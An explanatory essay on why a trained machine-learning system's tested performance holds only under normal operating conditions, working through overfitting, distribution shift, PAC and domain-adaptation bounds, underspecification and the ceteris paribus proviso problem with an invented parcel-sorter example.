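# Normal operating conditions for learning machines: why a trained system's good behaviour depends on a stable environment

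## What does "under normal conditions" mean for a learned machine?

A learned system is a machine whose behaviour comes from training on examples or rewards, whereas a designer works out an ordinary machine's behaviour and builds it in. Spam filters, speech recognisers, language models and a growing number of robots are learned systems. Anyone who buys one wants to know how it will behave in use. The natural answer is that it will do what it did in the tests, provided that its surroundings are normal. This condition is the normality proviso.

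Marino and Tamburrini (2006) argue in *Learning robots and human responsibility* that robots in homes and offices will probably have to learn, because such places vary so much. A buyer would like the user manual to state that the robot is "guaranteed to behave so-and-so if normal operational conditions are fulfilled", but Marino and Tamburrini doubt that a manufacturer can make this guarantee. They write that programmers and manufacturers may be unable to predict exactly what a learning robot will do, even in its intended environment, which leaves open who is responsible for any damage.

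### Where the idea comes from

The worry grew out of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Its founder, Norbert Wiener, argued against military uses of learning machines after the Second World War. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that such machines may develop unforeseen strategies at a pace that baffles their programmers. In *Intelligent machines and warfare*, Cordeschi and Tamburrini (2005) added to Wiener's argument an analysis of how present-day machines learn from examples and a discussion of ceteris paribus conditions for models of adaptive behaviour. *Ceteris paribus* is Latin for "other things being equal", and philosophers attach it to laws and claims that hold only when nothing interferes. For example, people still accept that "aspirin relieves headaches" even if one patient takes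 a tablet and then hits his head.

The first setting discussed was weapons. Asaro (2016), in *Roberto Cordeschi on cybernetics and autonomous weapons*, treats the 2005 paper as part of an effort to place autonomous weapons within the history of cybernetics. A machine that needs normal conditions is hard to rely on in war, because the enemy has every reason to disrupt them. A year after the 2005 paper, Marino and Tamburrini extended the discussion to homes and offices with their manual.

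### Training, testing and deployment

In an invented example, a depot hangs a camera over a conveyor belt to sort parcels automatically. Engineers photograph 50,000 parcels, staff record the right destination for each, and a learning program adjusts the sorter until its answers mostly match the staff's. This process is called training, and the 50,000 photographs with their recorded destinations are the training set. The engineers then try the sorter on the test set, another 5,000 parcels that they kept out of training, and it gets 200 of them wrong, or 4%. The depot accepts this error rate and starts using the sorter on real parcels, a stage called deployment.

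The machine's environment is everything outside it that affects its inputs or the results of its actions. This includes the lamps over the belt, the printers that customers use for their labels, and rain on the cardboard. It also includes people, such as a hurried worker who lays parcels face down.

When a system does as well on the test set as on the training set, developers treat this as evidence that it will do well on every case it has not met. By that reasoning, the sorter's 4% on the test parcels should hold for next month's parcels too. Marino and Tamburrini point out that this inference also assumes that the training and test examples are "representative" of the task, which may be false. Overfitting is one way the inference can fail. A system overfits when it settles on a rule that suits its training examples while some other rule, no better on those examples, would do better across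 all cases. The sorter might have learned that a blue corner means Leeds, because one Leeds shop with blue boxes happened to send a lot of the training parcels. Marino and Tamburrini quote a textbook report that overfitting cut the accuracy of ID3, a method that builds decision trees from examples, by 10 to 25% on most of five tasks with noisy data. Developers usually guard against overfitting with a test set, but a system can overfit the test data as well, for example if the engineers keep adjusting it until the test score looks good.

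Overfitting can make the sorter do worse than 4% even if the environment on the first day of deployment is the same as when the engineers took their photographs. A guarantee can therefore fail because the examples represented the depot poorly, or because they represented it well and the depot then changed. The hope that the depot will not change rests on an assumption philosophers call the uniformity of nature. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, describes it as the assumption that past occurrences entitle us to predict future ones because the world will not change drastically.

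### The guarantee as a conditional

Written out, the sentence in the manual has the form:

*If environment e is normal, machine M does B.*

For the sorter, *e* is the depot and its parcels, *M* is the trained sorter, and *B* is "sends about 96% of parcels to the right lorry". *B* has to be a rate because the engineers could not promise anything about a single parcel based on the tests. One misrouted parcel therefore does not refute the conditional.

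The conditional also doesn't imply that the sorter will fail when conditions in the depot are abnormal. The sorter may work well under new lamps, but the manager would no longer have a reason to expect 96%, because it was tested under the old ones. To rely on the sorter this morning, the manager needs grounds for believing the conditional and grounds for believing that the depot is normal today. The maker is responsible for providing the first, but can't provide the second from hundreds of miles away.

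Engineers have long specified conditions of use. The maker of an electric motor may rate it for air temperatures between −20 °C and 40 °C, and the manual promises normal performance only within that range. The motor's designer knows the reasons for both limits. In hotter air the insulation on the windings breaks down, and in colder air the grease in the bearings stiffens. Knowing this, the designer can also work out which conditions the manual can leave out, such as the colour of the walls, and roughly what will go wrong at 50 °C and how soon.

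The sorter also has a range, but nobody derived it. It came along with the examples. If the engineers took all their photographs between March and June, under one set of lamps, then the range is something like "spring parcels under these lamps", and no document records it. Worse, nobody knows whether the lamps matter. The sorter may cope with any lamp on the market and then fail when a large retailer moves its logo next to the postcode. A list of conditions for the motor can be short because its designer knows which features of the world affect it. For the sorter, that is most of what one would need to find out. (The comparison flatters the motor a little. Manufacturers also set ratings by testing, and the sorter's engineers know a fair amount about cameras and glare. They just cannot get from that knowledge to the sorter's limits in the way the motor's designer can.)

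A range can get into a machine without anybody writing it down. In *Machine Learning from Examples*, Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini (2005) analysed a small robot that was supposed to learn to navigate with no prior knowledge of the world. It has three built-in behaviours: heading for the goal, avoiding obstacles and wandering at random. The robot adds their weighted outputs together and learns by adjusting five numbers, including the weights, as it goes. At every step, the learning program checks how far the robot has recently moved, how much of that movement brought it nearer the goal, and how many obstacles it has sensed. If the robot is stuck, the program increases the random wandering until the robot gets free.

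When a robot is losing ground among obstacles, the program can use a set of adjustments called ballooning, which enlarges the off-limits zone around each obstacle by 0.5 at every step and makes the robot's wandering more persistent. This works well where obstacles stand in clusters, because the robot takes a wide path around them. But if the obstacles are evenly spread, with gaps just wide enough to pass through, the growing zones cover every gap, and the robot may never get close enough to an opening to find it. The right policy there is the opposite one, squeezing, which shrinks the zones and lets the pull of the goal take the robot through. Datteri and colleagues conclude that an action's success depends on whether the default assumptions about the environment are true.

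This case concerns a single simple robot, and the argument rests on how the learning program works, with some support from experiments reported elsewhere. But it does show that the environment alone doesn't determine whether conditions are normal, which talk of "normal conditions" tends to hide. The same evenly spread field is normal for a robot that squeezes and abnormal for one that balloons. Normal conditions for a particular system are the states of the environment in which it can be expected to behave as it did in training and testing. The week before Christmas is normal to everyone who works at a depot, but it may be very abnormal for a sorter that learned in spring.

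The robot also has only five numbers to adjust, so a patient reader can look at "+0.5" and work out that somebody was assuming clusters. A modern network may have billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read its assumptions off them in this way. In *Learning robots interacting with humans*, Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) argued more generally that a robot can learn successfully only with the help of background hypotheses, and that because these are conjectures, there are limits to how well anyone can predict or control what the robot will do around people. They also note that methods for moving a robot safely through a space usually become much less reliable as the space gets more cluttered, so machines that don't learn can be sensitive to their surroundings too.

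Engineers have often met this condition by making the environment normal themselves. They put the robot in a factory, where the floor is flat and parts arrive the same way up. According to *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots* (Baldini, 2026), robots still work mostly in industry and other highly controlled places because they cannot deal with the unexpected situations of the open world. A parcel depot is somewhere in between, because its manager controls the lamps but not what customers stick on their boxes.

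### Four reasons for a bad outcome

Suppose that a parcel which should have gone to Leeds leaves on the lorry for Bristol. There are at least four quite different explanations.

1. The machine has a fault. A cable has worked loose and the camera delivers half a picture. The machine on the belt is no longer the *M* that passed the test.
2. The environment is abnormal. A courier firm has switched to glossy labels, and glare from the lamps wipes out the postcode. The sorter itself is exactly as it was.
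3. Somebody specified the task wrongly. The recipient had moved from Bristol to Leeds and paid for redirection, but when the staff recorded the right answers for training they copied the address on the label. The sorter did *B*, and *B* was the wrong thing to want.
4. The error falls within the accepted rate. The label was a bit smudged, as some labels are, and this parcel belongs to the 4%. If the depot handles 10,000 parcels a day, it should expect about 400 of these on a day when nothing whatever is wrong.

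Of the four cases, only the glossy labels involve the proviso about normal conditions. Each case calls for a different response: replacing a cable, training on new examples, restating the task, or doing nothing. They are easy to confuse because the parcel ends up in Bristol every time.

A wrongly specified task is the easiest fault to overlook, because the machine passes every check. Datteri (2013) makes a related point about medical robots in *Predicting the Long-Term Effects of Human-Robot Interaction*, using the Lokomat, a rehabilitation robot, as his example. He argues that many of the supposedly new questions about responsibility in this field are familiar engineering problems, and that the hard new ones arise where *normal* robot behaviour causes the harm. Restoring normal conditions would not prevent harm of that kind.

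An accepted error rate also limits only how often a learner errs, not how bad the errors are. Marino and Tamburrini make this point using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a mathematical theory of when a learner can, with high probability, come close to the right rule. Even when the theory's guarantee holds, the few errors it permits could be disastrous. The depot's 4% error rate means 400 misrouted parcels a day, which is a nuisance if they contain socks but could be dangerous if one contains a patient's medicine.

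The manager can rarely tell from a single misread parcel whether the cause was glare or an unlucky smudge, but counting errors over many parcels helps. In 1,000 normal parcels one expects 40 errors, and if the errors are independent, chance will usually keep the number between about 28 and 52. Ninety errors would mean that something has changed, although the count alone would not show whether the cause was a loose cable or a new kind of label. Counting can also miss a complete failure. Suppose the firm with the glossy labels sends one parcel in a hundred, and the sorter misreads every one of them, so that the firm's customers receive nothing. The expected total rises only from 40 to about 50, which is still within the normal range.

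If nobody has fixed beforehand what counts as normal, the maker may also be tempted to blame any bad week on the labels, the rain or December, which would leave the guarantee in the manual covering nothing. The obvious way to make the guarantee more precise is to replace "normal" with "free of perturbing factors", meaning features of the environment whose presence makes the system depart from its expected behaviour. Glare would be one such factor, and an inspector can at least check for it with a light meter.

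## Why does a trained system depend on a stable environment?

A learned system needs a clause about normal operating conditions, however it is worded, for two reasons. Its designers build expectations about the environment into its learning rule. Its engineers then measure its performance on a test set, and the results apply in deployment only if the new cases come from the same source as the test cases. The small navigating robot is the simplest example of a learning rule that depends on its surroundings, because the numbers involved fit in a short table.

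### What the learning rule takes for granted

Clark and Ram (1992), in *Learning Momentum*, described a robot controller meant to improve as it crossed unfamiliar ground, without any high-level planning, and tried it out in extensive simulations. This is the robot that Datteri and colleagues later analysed. Each of its three behaviours produces a response

*r = γ × b(s)*

where *s* is what the sensors register, *b(s)* is the movement that the behaviour prescribes for it, and *γ* is the gain, a number that sets how much the behaviour counts. The controller adds up the three responses. If the goal pulls the robot north with strength 1.0 and an obstacle pushes it south with strength 0.8, the robot creeps north. Cut the goal's gain by a third and it backs away.

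The learning program compares its averages of recent movement, progress and sensed obstacles with fixed thresholds to decide which of four situations the robot is in: barely moving, getting closer to the goal, moving away from it among obstacles, or moving away from it in the open. Each situation has its own list of amounts to add to the robot's five adjustable numbers. Datteri and colleagues give two of the lists.

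| Number | What it controls | Barely moving | Losing ground among obstacles (ballooning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Np* | persistence of the random wandering | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| *Nm* | strength of the random wandering | +0.1 | +0.05 |
| *Gm* | pull of the goal | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| *Og* | push away from obstacles | −0.1 | +0.01 |
| *Os* | size of the zone around each obstacle | −0.5 | +0.5 |

For squeezing they give no amounts, only the direction: *Os* and *Og* go down.

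An example with invented distances, in the units of *Os*, shows why ballooning fails when obstacles are evenly spread. Suppose that the zone around each obstacle starts at 0.5 and that the gaps between obstacles are 4 wide. After three steps of ballooning, each zone has grown to 2, so the zones on either side of a gap meet and the robot has no free space to aim for. Meanwhile, the pull of the goal, which might have taken it through, has dropped by 0.15. If the same obstacles were in tight clusters with open ground 40 wide between them, the zones would need 39 steps to close that ground, giving the robot plenty of time to walk round.

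The "barely moving" list would take 0.5 off the zones at every step, but the program uses it only when the robot has almost stopped, and ballooning keeps the robot moving by increasing its random wandering. A robot that drifts in front of a row of closed gaps is still "losing ground among obstacles", so it goes on ballooning. A ceiling on the zones would help if it were below half the width of a gap. Lee and Arkin note in *Adaptive Multi-Robot Behavior via Learning Momentum* that the method keeps every number within bounds, but the designer would have to know how wide the gaps are to set a bound that saves the robot here.

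Datteri and colleagues point out that a designer has to choose between ballooning and squeezing, based on knowledge of the field the robot will meet, because neither program makes that choice. *Learning robots interacting with humans* extends the point to reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in general.

What happened when the method moved to a new task supports this reading. Lee and Arkin took it from crossing obstacle fields to a simulated team of robots that guard a target against intruders. They wrote a new table for it, with five new situations such as "flanking enemy", and remarked that the situations tend to depend on the application. They also ran teams with fixed weights for comparison. In one of these the pull towards the target was very weak (0.02, where another fixed team had 0.1), so its robots ranged far out and often did about as well as the learning robots. But the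 simulations always had enemies in them. With no enemies about, Lee and Arkin point out, these robots push one another apart and keep drifting away from the thing they are supposed to guard. The intruder-filled tests could not have revealed this. (These particular robots didn't learn anything, so the trouble isn't peculiar to learning. A learning rule is one more place for it to hide.)

The robot can partly overcome this problem by identifying its surroundings first. In *Selection of Behavioral Parameters*, Lee, Likhachev and Arkin (2002) had their robot match its situation to a stored case, take its starting parameters from that case, and then adjust them. In simulation, the combination beat the adjusting rule alone but did no better than stored cases alone. On physical robots, it clearly beat both. The robot still needs an environment that resembles a stored case, but this is a weaker requirement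 than clusters everywhere.

A cleverer rule could quite possibly suit two or three particular environments, but a group of results in computer science called the no-free-lunch theorems shows that no rule can suit all of them. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates these results with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not each morning. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. If a learning algorithm is anything that turns the record so far into a guess about today, there are 128 possible algorithms. Each of them makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. An algorithm that expects more of the same does well when the oatmeal is consistent, but makes more mistakes in the other histories.

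Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept from such results that, for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other algorithm does well. Ballooning and squeezing are a small example. A designer can choose some environments for a learning rule to suit, but not all of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the stronger conclusion, which some have drawn, that all learning algorithms are equally good. That conclusion requires every possible history to be equally probable, which nobody has justified and which comes close to assuming that learning is impossible.

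### What a test score guarantees

The sorter's maker could argue that its learning rule's assumptions hardly matter if it sends 96% of the test parcels to the right lorry. The strength of that argument depends on what can be inferred from the 96%.

The standard tool is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Take *n* test parcels, picked independently of one another, and a sorter that nobody adjusts after seeing the results. Let *E* be the share of test parcels that the sorter misroutes. Let *R* be its true error rate, meaning the probability that it misroutes a fresh parcel from the source that supplied the test parcels. Then for any margin *t*

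*Pr(|E − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)*

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve, which gives *t* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*). With the depot's 5,000 test parcels the margin is 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate should lie between 2.1% and 5.9%. With 10,000 test parcels and the same 4% score the margin is about 1.4 points. (Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate, so it is generous. A calculation that uses the rarity of the errors gives a margin nearer 0.4 points for 10,000 parcels.)

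To see where the environment comes in, write *P* for the probabilities with which different parcels turn up in the test, each paired with its right destination, and *Q* for the same probabilities in deployment. The engineers' reasoning then has four steps:

1. On 10,000 test parcels the sorter misrouted 4%.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, its error rate under *P* is, with 95% confidence, within 1.4 points of 4%.
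3. *Q* is the same as *P*.
4. So its error rate in deployment is also within 1.4 points of 4%.

Step 3 is the normality proviso. The test provides no evidence for it, because every test parcel came from *P*. Testing another million parcels from *P* would shrink the margin in step 2 to almost nothing but would still provide no evidence for step 3.

The theory of training has the same gap. In PAC learning, a learner succeeds if, for any small *ε* and *δ*, it can use a reasonable amount of data and computing to find, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a rule whose error is at most *ε*. In the simplest case the learner has a finite list of *H* candidate rules, one of them perfect, and it picks any rule that fits all *m* training examples. Call a rule bad if its error is above *ε*. A bad rule fits one random example with probability less than 1 − *ε*, and *m* independent examples with probability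 less than (1 − *ε*)*ᵐ*. The chance that some bad rule on the list fits them all is therefore below *H*(1 − *ε*)*ᵐ*, and this falls under *δ* once

*m ≥ (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ))*

With a million candidate rules, a permitted error of 4% and 95% confidence, about 420 examples are enough, whatever mixture of parcels the depot handles. But the error is measured under the same probabilities that produced the examples. If the probabilities are different in deployment, a rule that passed as good can still make too many errors there.

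Marino and Tamburrini doubt that robot makers could get a certificate from PAC theory even if the environment stayed the same. The theory requires the candidate rules to include a close approximation of the right one, and its basic model allows no wrongly labelled training examples. For a machine that learns to recognise tigers from pictures, it isn't even clear how to state the right rule. They also cite a proof that rules as simple as "A and B, or C and D" are not PAC-learnable, but the proof covers only learners that must state their answer in that same form, and it relies on a widely believed conjecture about computation. Learners that can state their answer in a less restricted form can learn such rules. The practical methods they discuss rely on the engineers' belief that their examples are representative, whereas PAC theory assumes they are drawn at random. Random draws make a sample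 representative of its source, within limits that can be calculated, but they don't ensure that the source represents the conditions the machine will meet later.

Starting in the 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a more general theory that also covers infinite sets of candidate rules. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni summarized their book on the theory's implications for philosophy in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009). They say the theory's guarantees hold whatever the background probabilities are, but in the simplest case the same unknown probabilities must govern both the training data and the new cases.

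The statistician Glenn Shafer, one of the four critics, wondered whether many real applications meet this condition, and he traced the doubt to 1703. Jacob Bernoulli had written to Leibniz that if the younger person outlives the older in 1,000 pairs and dies first in 500, one may conclude that the younger is twice as likely to outlive the older as to die first. Leibniz replied that "new diseases attack mankind", so no number of recorded deaths limits what may happen later.

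Shafer also reports that the data sets on which researchers compare learning methods generally fail tests of exchangeability, the property that the order of the cases makes no difference to their probabilities. Researchers therefore routinely shuffle the data first. Suppose the depot's engineers shuffled their 55,000 photographs from March to June before setting 5,000 aside for testing. The test set would resemble the training set because of the shuffling. If they had instead trained on March to May and tested on June, the score would have reflected any effect of the change in month, and it would have been a better guide to performance in July.

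### What happens when the source changes

Suppose that 5% of parcels now arrive with the glossy labels and that the sorter misroutes 60% of these. On the other 95% it still errs at its old rate. The overall error rate is

*0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.8% + 3.0% = 6.8%*

On a day with 10,000 parcels, the system misroutes 680 where the manager expected 400. That 6.8% error rate is also well above the 5.4% that the test on 10,000 parcels seemed to allow. The calculation behind the 5.4% was correct, but it applied to parcels from *P*, and the parcels now come from *Q*.

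How bad can it get? Let *A* be the set of all cases that the sorter gets wrong, each case being a photograph together with its right destination. The error rate is *P(A)* in the test and *Q(A)* in deployment. The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between *P(S)* and *Q(S)* for any set of cases *S* whatsoever. Since *A* is one such set, the error rate cannot change by more than this distance:

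*|R_Q − R_P| ≤ TV(P, Q)*

If 95% of the deployment parcels come from the old source and 5% from a new one, the distance is at most 5 points, so the error rate can't exceed 9%. That limit is nearly exact, since the rate would be 8.8% if the sorter misrouted every glossy parcel.

The inequality helps much less when a change affects every parcel slightly. Suppose the depot fits warmer lamps, and every photograph comes out slightly yellower than any in the test. Then *P* and *Q* have no cases in common, the distance is 100 points, and the inequality allows any error rate, even though the sorter may work exactly as before. Total variation counts every difference between the two sources, including those that have no effect on any rule the sorter could have learned.

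Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, replaced it with a distance that counts only differences visible to the candidate rules. They stated their result for yes-or-no questions, though the argument works equally well for a sorter with many lorries. For every rule *h* among the candidates,

*R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ*

The first term is the rule's error rate under the old conditions, which the engineers estimate with a test set.

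Two candidate rules may disagree at different rates on old parcels and new ones. The middle term, ½*d*, is the largest difference between those rates for any pair of candidates. If two rules disagree on 1% of the old parcels and 9% of the new, the term is at least 8 percentage points. Engineers can estimate it from photographs alone, because they can see that two rules disagree without knowing which is right.

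The last term, *λ*, is the smallest sum of error rates on the old and new parcels that any single candidate rule could achieve. It is small only if some candidate does well on both.

For the proof, let *g* be the candidate that achieves *λ*. On a new parcel, *h* can be wrong only if *g* is also wrong or the two disagree. *h* and *g* disagree on new parcels at most ½*d* more often than on old ones, and on an old parcel they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these together gives the three terms.

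Nobody can measure *λ* without the right answers for the new parcels, which somebody has to write down. If the depot starts sending its York parcels, 6% of the total, on the Leeds lorry, the photographs will look the same as before, so *d* is zero. But the sorter's error rate will rise from 4% to nearly 10%. Any rule that goes by the photograph must get each York parcel wrong under either the old arrangement or the new one, so *λ* is at least 6%. Monitoring only the inputs would miss this change, so it can't detect every departure from normal conditions.

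The glossy labels are the reverse case, because the labels look different but the correct destination for each address hasn't changed. In the Abstracta symposium, Shafer remarks that many methods predict well even when the inputs drift, provided that the relation between input and answer stays fairly stable. He plausibly uses this to explain why methods built on an unrealistic assumption succeed so often, but it doesn't guarantee good predictions. A stable relation means only that a correct rule stays correct. The sorter had never seen glare, so it may not have learned the correct rule for it, and an error rate of 60% can occur even when the relation hasn't changed.

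In their reply, Harman and Kulkarni accept that conditions change over time, but answer that the basic theory works well enough if the change is slow enough. They mention reading handwritten zip codes as a task where the assumption is reasonable. The total variation inequality gives "slow enough" a meaning. If the distance between one week's parcels and the next week's never exceeds 0.1 points, the error rate can rise by at most 0.1 points a week. Over 50 weeks this can add up to 5 points, which would more than double the sorter's errors without any one week looking unusual. So the test score stays usable for a time under slow drift, but the engineers need some idea of how fast conditions are changing to know when to test or train again.

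### Equal scores, different machines

Training on the same photographs can produce many different sorters, and the test set may not show which one to choose. Suppose one copy goes by the printed postcode and another by a barcode beside it. If the postcode and barcode always matched in spring, both copies have a 4% error rate, and a larger test set from the same spring would not distinguish them. If a courier firm then changes its barcodes, the copy that relies on them fails while the other keeps working.

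D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different systems that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices during training. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary test photographs, but their scores varied much more on some kinds of artificially degraded photographs. Models that graded eye scans showed a similar pattern when the scans came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

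This fault differs from overfitting, because an underspecified sorter's test score may accurately measure its error rate on parcels like the old ones. The problem appears in the middle term of the Ben-David inequality. Two rules that each err on 4% of the old parcels can disagree on at most 8% of them, but they could disagree on nearly all of the new ones.

Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, later compared a wide range of models on several image tasks and found that those with better ordinary test scores usually did better under changed conditions too. The relation was strikingly regular, though weaker on some data, including tissue slides from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, then showed cases where the models that did better under ordinary conditions did worse under changed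 ones, and argued that earlier comparisons could have missed such cases because of the models they included. These findings are consistent with those of D'Amour and colleagues, whose copies had nearly equal test scores. A buyer choosing between a sorter at 4% and one at 12% should still normally take the better one. If both are at 4%, the buyer can't use the score to choose between them and would need to try them under the new conditions.

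### Past success and the regress

The natural defence of the sorter is that it has run at 4% for a year, through new lamps and two changes of courier, so it will surely run at 4% next week.

The inference assumes that next week will resemble the past year in whatever respects matter to the sorter. The fact that each week so far has resembled the weeks before it can't justify this assumption, because concluding that the next week will too makes the same inference again. This is David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reconstruction, Hume argues that pure logic can't show that induction will do well, because there is no contradiction in supposing that it won't, and that experience can't show it either, because any argument from experience already uses induction.

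Datteri and colleagues find the same regress in an ordinary engineering procedure. To correct overfitting in the decision trees that ID3 builds, engineers take a second set of examples, the validation set, and cut off a branch if the smaller tree does at least as well on them. This helps if the validation set represents the task better than the training set did. But a sceptic can ask how anyone knows that it does, and a third set of examples would raise the same question. Datteri and colleagues also note that human experts can often pick out good examples of a concept without being able to state their criteria. Engineers turn to learning from examples mostly when nobody can state the criteria, and in those cases nobody can properly check whether the examples are representative.

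Even the way we score a system's record can assume a stable environment. The philosopher Suppes, in *Learning and Projectibility*, objects to overall success rates because they respond slowly to change. If the sorter has handled 10,000 parcels with 9,600 successes and then fails 20 times in a row, its overall rate falls only from 96% to 95.8%. For changing environments, Suppes prefers a score that gives older results less weight. If the latest result always gets a weight of 10%, the same 20 failures would take the score from 96% to about 12%. An average over the whole year is the right summary if all the weeks are alike, so anyone who uses it is assuming that they are. Suppes also thinks that a relatively stationary environment, such as the dinosaurs had for many millions of years, helps a predictor far more than good scientific method does.

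One of the two main replies to the regress, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald take from the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, is that Hume misdescribed what induction needs. Every inductive inference requires some assumption about the world, but it doesn't follow that they all require the same one, that nature is uniform. The sorter needs labels, lamps and lorry routes to stay much as they were, but it doesn't need all of nature to be uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald grant that the regress survives this reply, since each local assumption needs support from another induction with assumptions of its own. They still count the reply as progress because it is closer to how people justify conclusions in real inquiry. That seems right, since a manager can check the lamps but has no way to check that nature is uniform.

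The other reply is that learning theory was only ever meant to establish conditional reliability. Harman and Kulkarni describe their aim as finding out what mathematics alone can show about induction, and they deny that this amounts to a complete theory of inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the idea more precise. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules that somebody has chosen. We can reasonably ask only that such an algorithm do as well as possible with the model it is given. By that standard, choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the training data is better than choosing the one with the most, even though no method succeeds in every environment.

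This reply succeeds against the sceptic who holds that no learning method is more justified than another, but it is less useful to someone about to rely on a machine. Michael Strevens, another critic in the Abstracta symposium, imagines a traveller boarding an aircraft who is told only that the theory behind its design came from a method that will eventually lead to the truth. Harman and Kulkarni answer that their theory, unlike those Strevens mostly has in mind, concerns the next cases, and that the data do support a particular answer about the next case. The data do provide that support if the next case comes from the same source. Making the guarantee relative to a model doesn't remove this condition. The engineers could give the algorithm an excellent set of candidate rules and train it faultlessly, and it could still send the York parcels to Leeds on Monday if the source has changed.

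The people at the depot have to check empirically whether the sorter's assumptions still hold, because the mathematics can't establish that. To do so, they must first know what the assumptions are. Otherwise the manager may check the lamps every morning and never learn that the sorter depends on the barcode.

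## Can "the environment is normal" be restated as "nothing perturbs it"?

The manager can't check the sorter's assumptions without a list of them, and the word "normal" doesn't provide one. Restating the guarantee in terms of perturbing factors is meant to produce that list.

The guarantee so far has the form

*If environment e is normal, machine M does B.*

Let *F* be the class of perturbing factors, with glare as one member. A faint reflection in the corner of a label does no harm, so each factor also needs a threshold below which it doesn't count. The guarantee then becomes

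*If no factor from F is present in e above its threshold, M does B.*

Suppose *F* contains only glare, with a threshold of 2% of the label's area. The maker now promises in the manual that the sorter will send about 96% of parcels to the right lorry as long as glare never covers more than 2% of a label. This improves on the old sentence because a bad week without glare would refute it. But it is almost certainly false, since many other things could cause a bad week. The restatement therefore depends on a good method for deciding which factors belong to *F*.

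### Listing the factors

The simplest method is to list the perturbations. The engineers go through their test records and write down glare, dim lamps, wet cardboard and parcels lying face down. An inspector can then check that none of these is present. But if a spider spins a web across the lens, the sorter may work badly for a week even though the inspector finds nothing on the list. The engineers can add spiders' webs, but they have no more reason than before to think the list is complete.

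Philosophers of science know this problem from laws that need a proviso, a condition without which the law would be false. Lange (1993) discussed the law that a heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature. The bar won't do so if somebody hammers on its ends or a rigid casing grips four of its six sides, and Lange thought nobody could state all such exceptions at once. Strevens (2012) notes in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* that some writers think an exact statement of such a regularity might have to be infinitely long.

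In conversation, people cut the list of exceptions short. Lange's *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* gives the example that only aristocrats were commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had been especially gallant as a seaman, "or something like that". A reader who knows how patronage works can guess which other exceptions are like these. But whether a spider's web is "like" glare depends on how the sorter works, which nobody knows.

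Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, reply that the law about the metal bar holds exactly if there are no external stresses on the bar's boundary. This one condition replaces a list of possible interferences, because hammers, casings and anything else that might restrain the bar have to push on its surface.

Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, had dealt with a harder-looking case in much the same way. To predict a planet's path from Newton's laws, an astronomer has to assume that only gravity acts on it. That excludes friction, magnetism, radiation pressure and, Hempel added, any "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". Physics can express this assumption in its own terms, because the *f* in *f = ma* is the total force. The astronomer can assume that the total force on each body equals the gravitational pull of the other, which excludes all these other influences.

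Both lists can be completed because physics has a quantity through which every interference must act. The sorter seems to have something similar, since the depot can influence its choice of lorry only through the photograph. The condition "the photograph is one that the sorter reads correctly" would cover both glare and webs, but nobody knows how to identify such photographs except by letting the sorter sort them and checking the results. An engineer, by contrast, can measure the stress on a bar without first seeing how far the bar expands. The condition also doesn't help an inspector with the York parcels, where the right answer changed but the photographs stayed the same.

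The philosopher Jerry Fodor hoped that a more basic science could supply the missing conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), he thought that psychology cannot explain the exceptions to its generalisations in its own terms, but that neurology, or at worst physics, might. For the parcel sorter, the more basic science is the network's arithmetic. Its engineers can read every number inside the network and use the arithmetic to explain every misrouted parcel. But each explanation covers only one parcel and consists of millions of multiplications, which an inspector can't check for in a depot.

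Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, argue that many philosophers have misread Hempel. His concern was that the astronomer needs a word from the theory, "force", to state the proviso, not that the list might be endless. He attached provisos to particular uses of a theory and left the laws themselves unqualified. By a proviso he meant the assumption that nothing affects the outcome except what the person applying the theory has already allowed for. The manager has to assume the same about the depot each morning. The sorter's guarantee can therefore be useful without being a law of nature, but the manager has no theory of the sorter that supplies a word like "force".

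### Counting whatever would stop the machine

A maker who despairs of the list can define *F* as everything that would stop the sorter from doing *B*, including things that nobody has thought of. The definition leaves nothing out, and the guarantee now amounts to

*If nothing stops M from doing B, M does B.*

Lange combined the two failures into a dilemma. The law is false without its clause, and empty if the clause is broad enough to make it true. Earman and Roberts illustrate emptiness with the law that prices rise when demand rises and supply stays the same. If "so long as nothing interferes" is added, the law may mean only that the price will rise "unless it doesn't".

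The sentence about the sorter has a little content. Perturbing factors are by definition features of the environment, so the sentence implies that the sorter won't fail because of a loose cable. But the manager can't use the sentence, since the only way to find out that nothing in the depot would stop the sorter is to wait and see where the parcels go.

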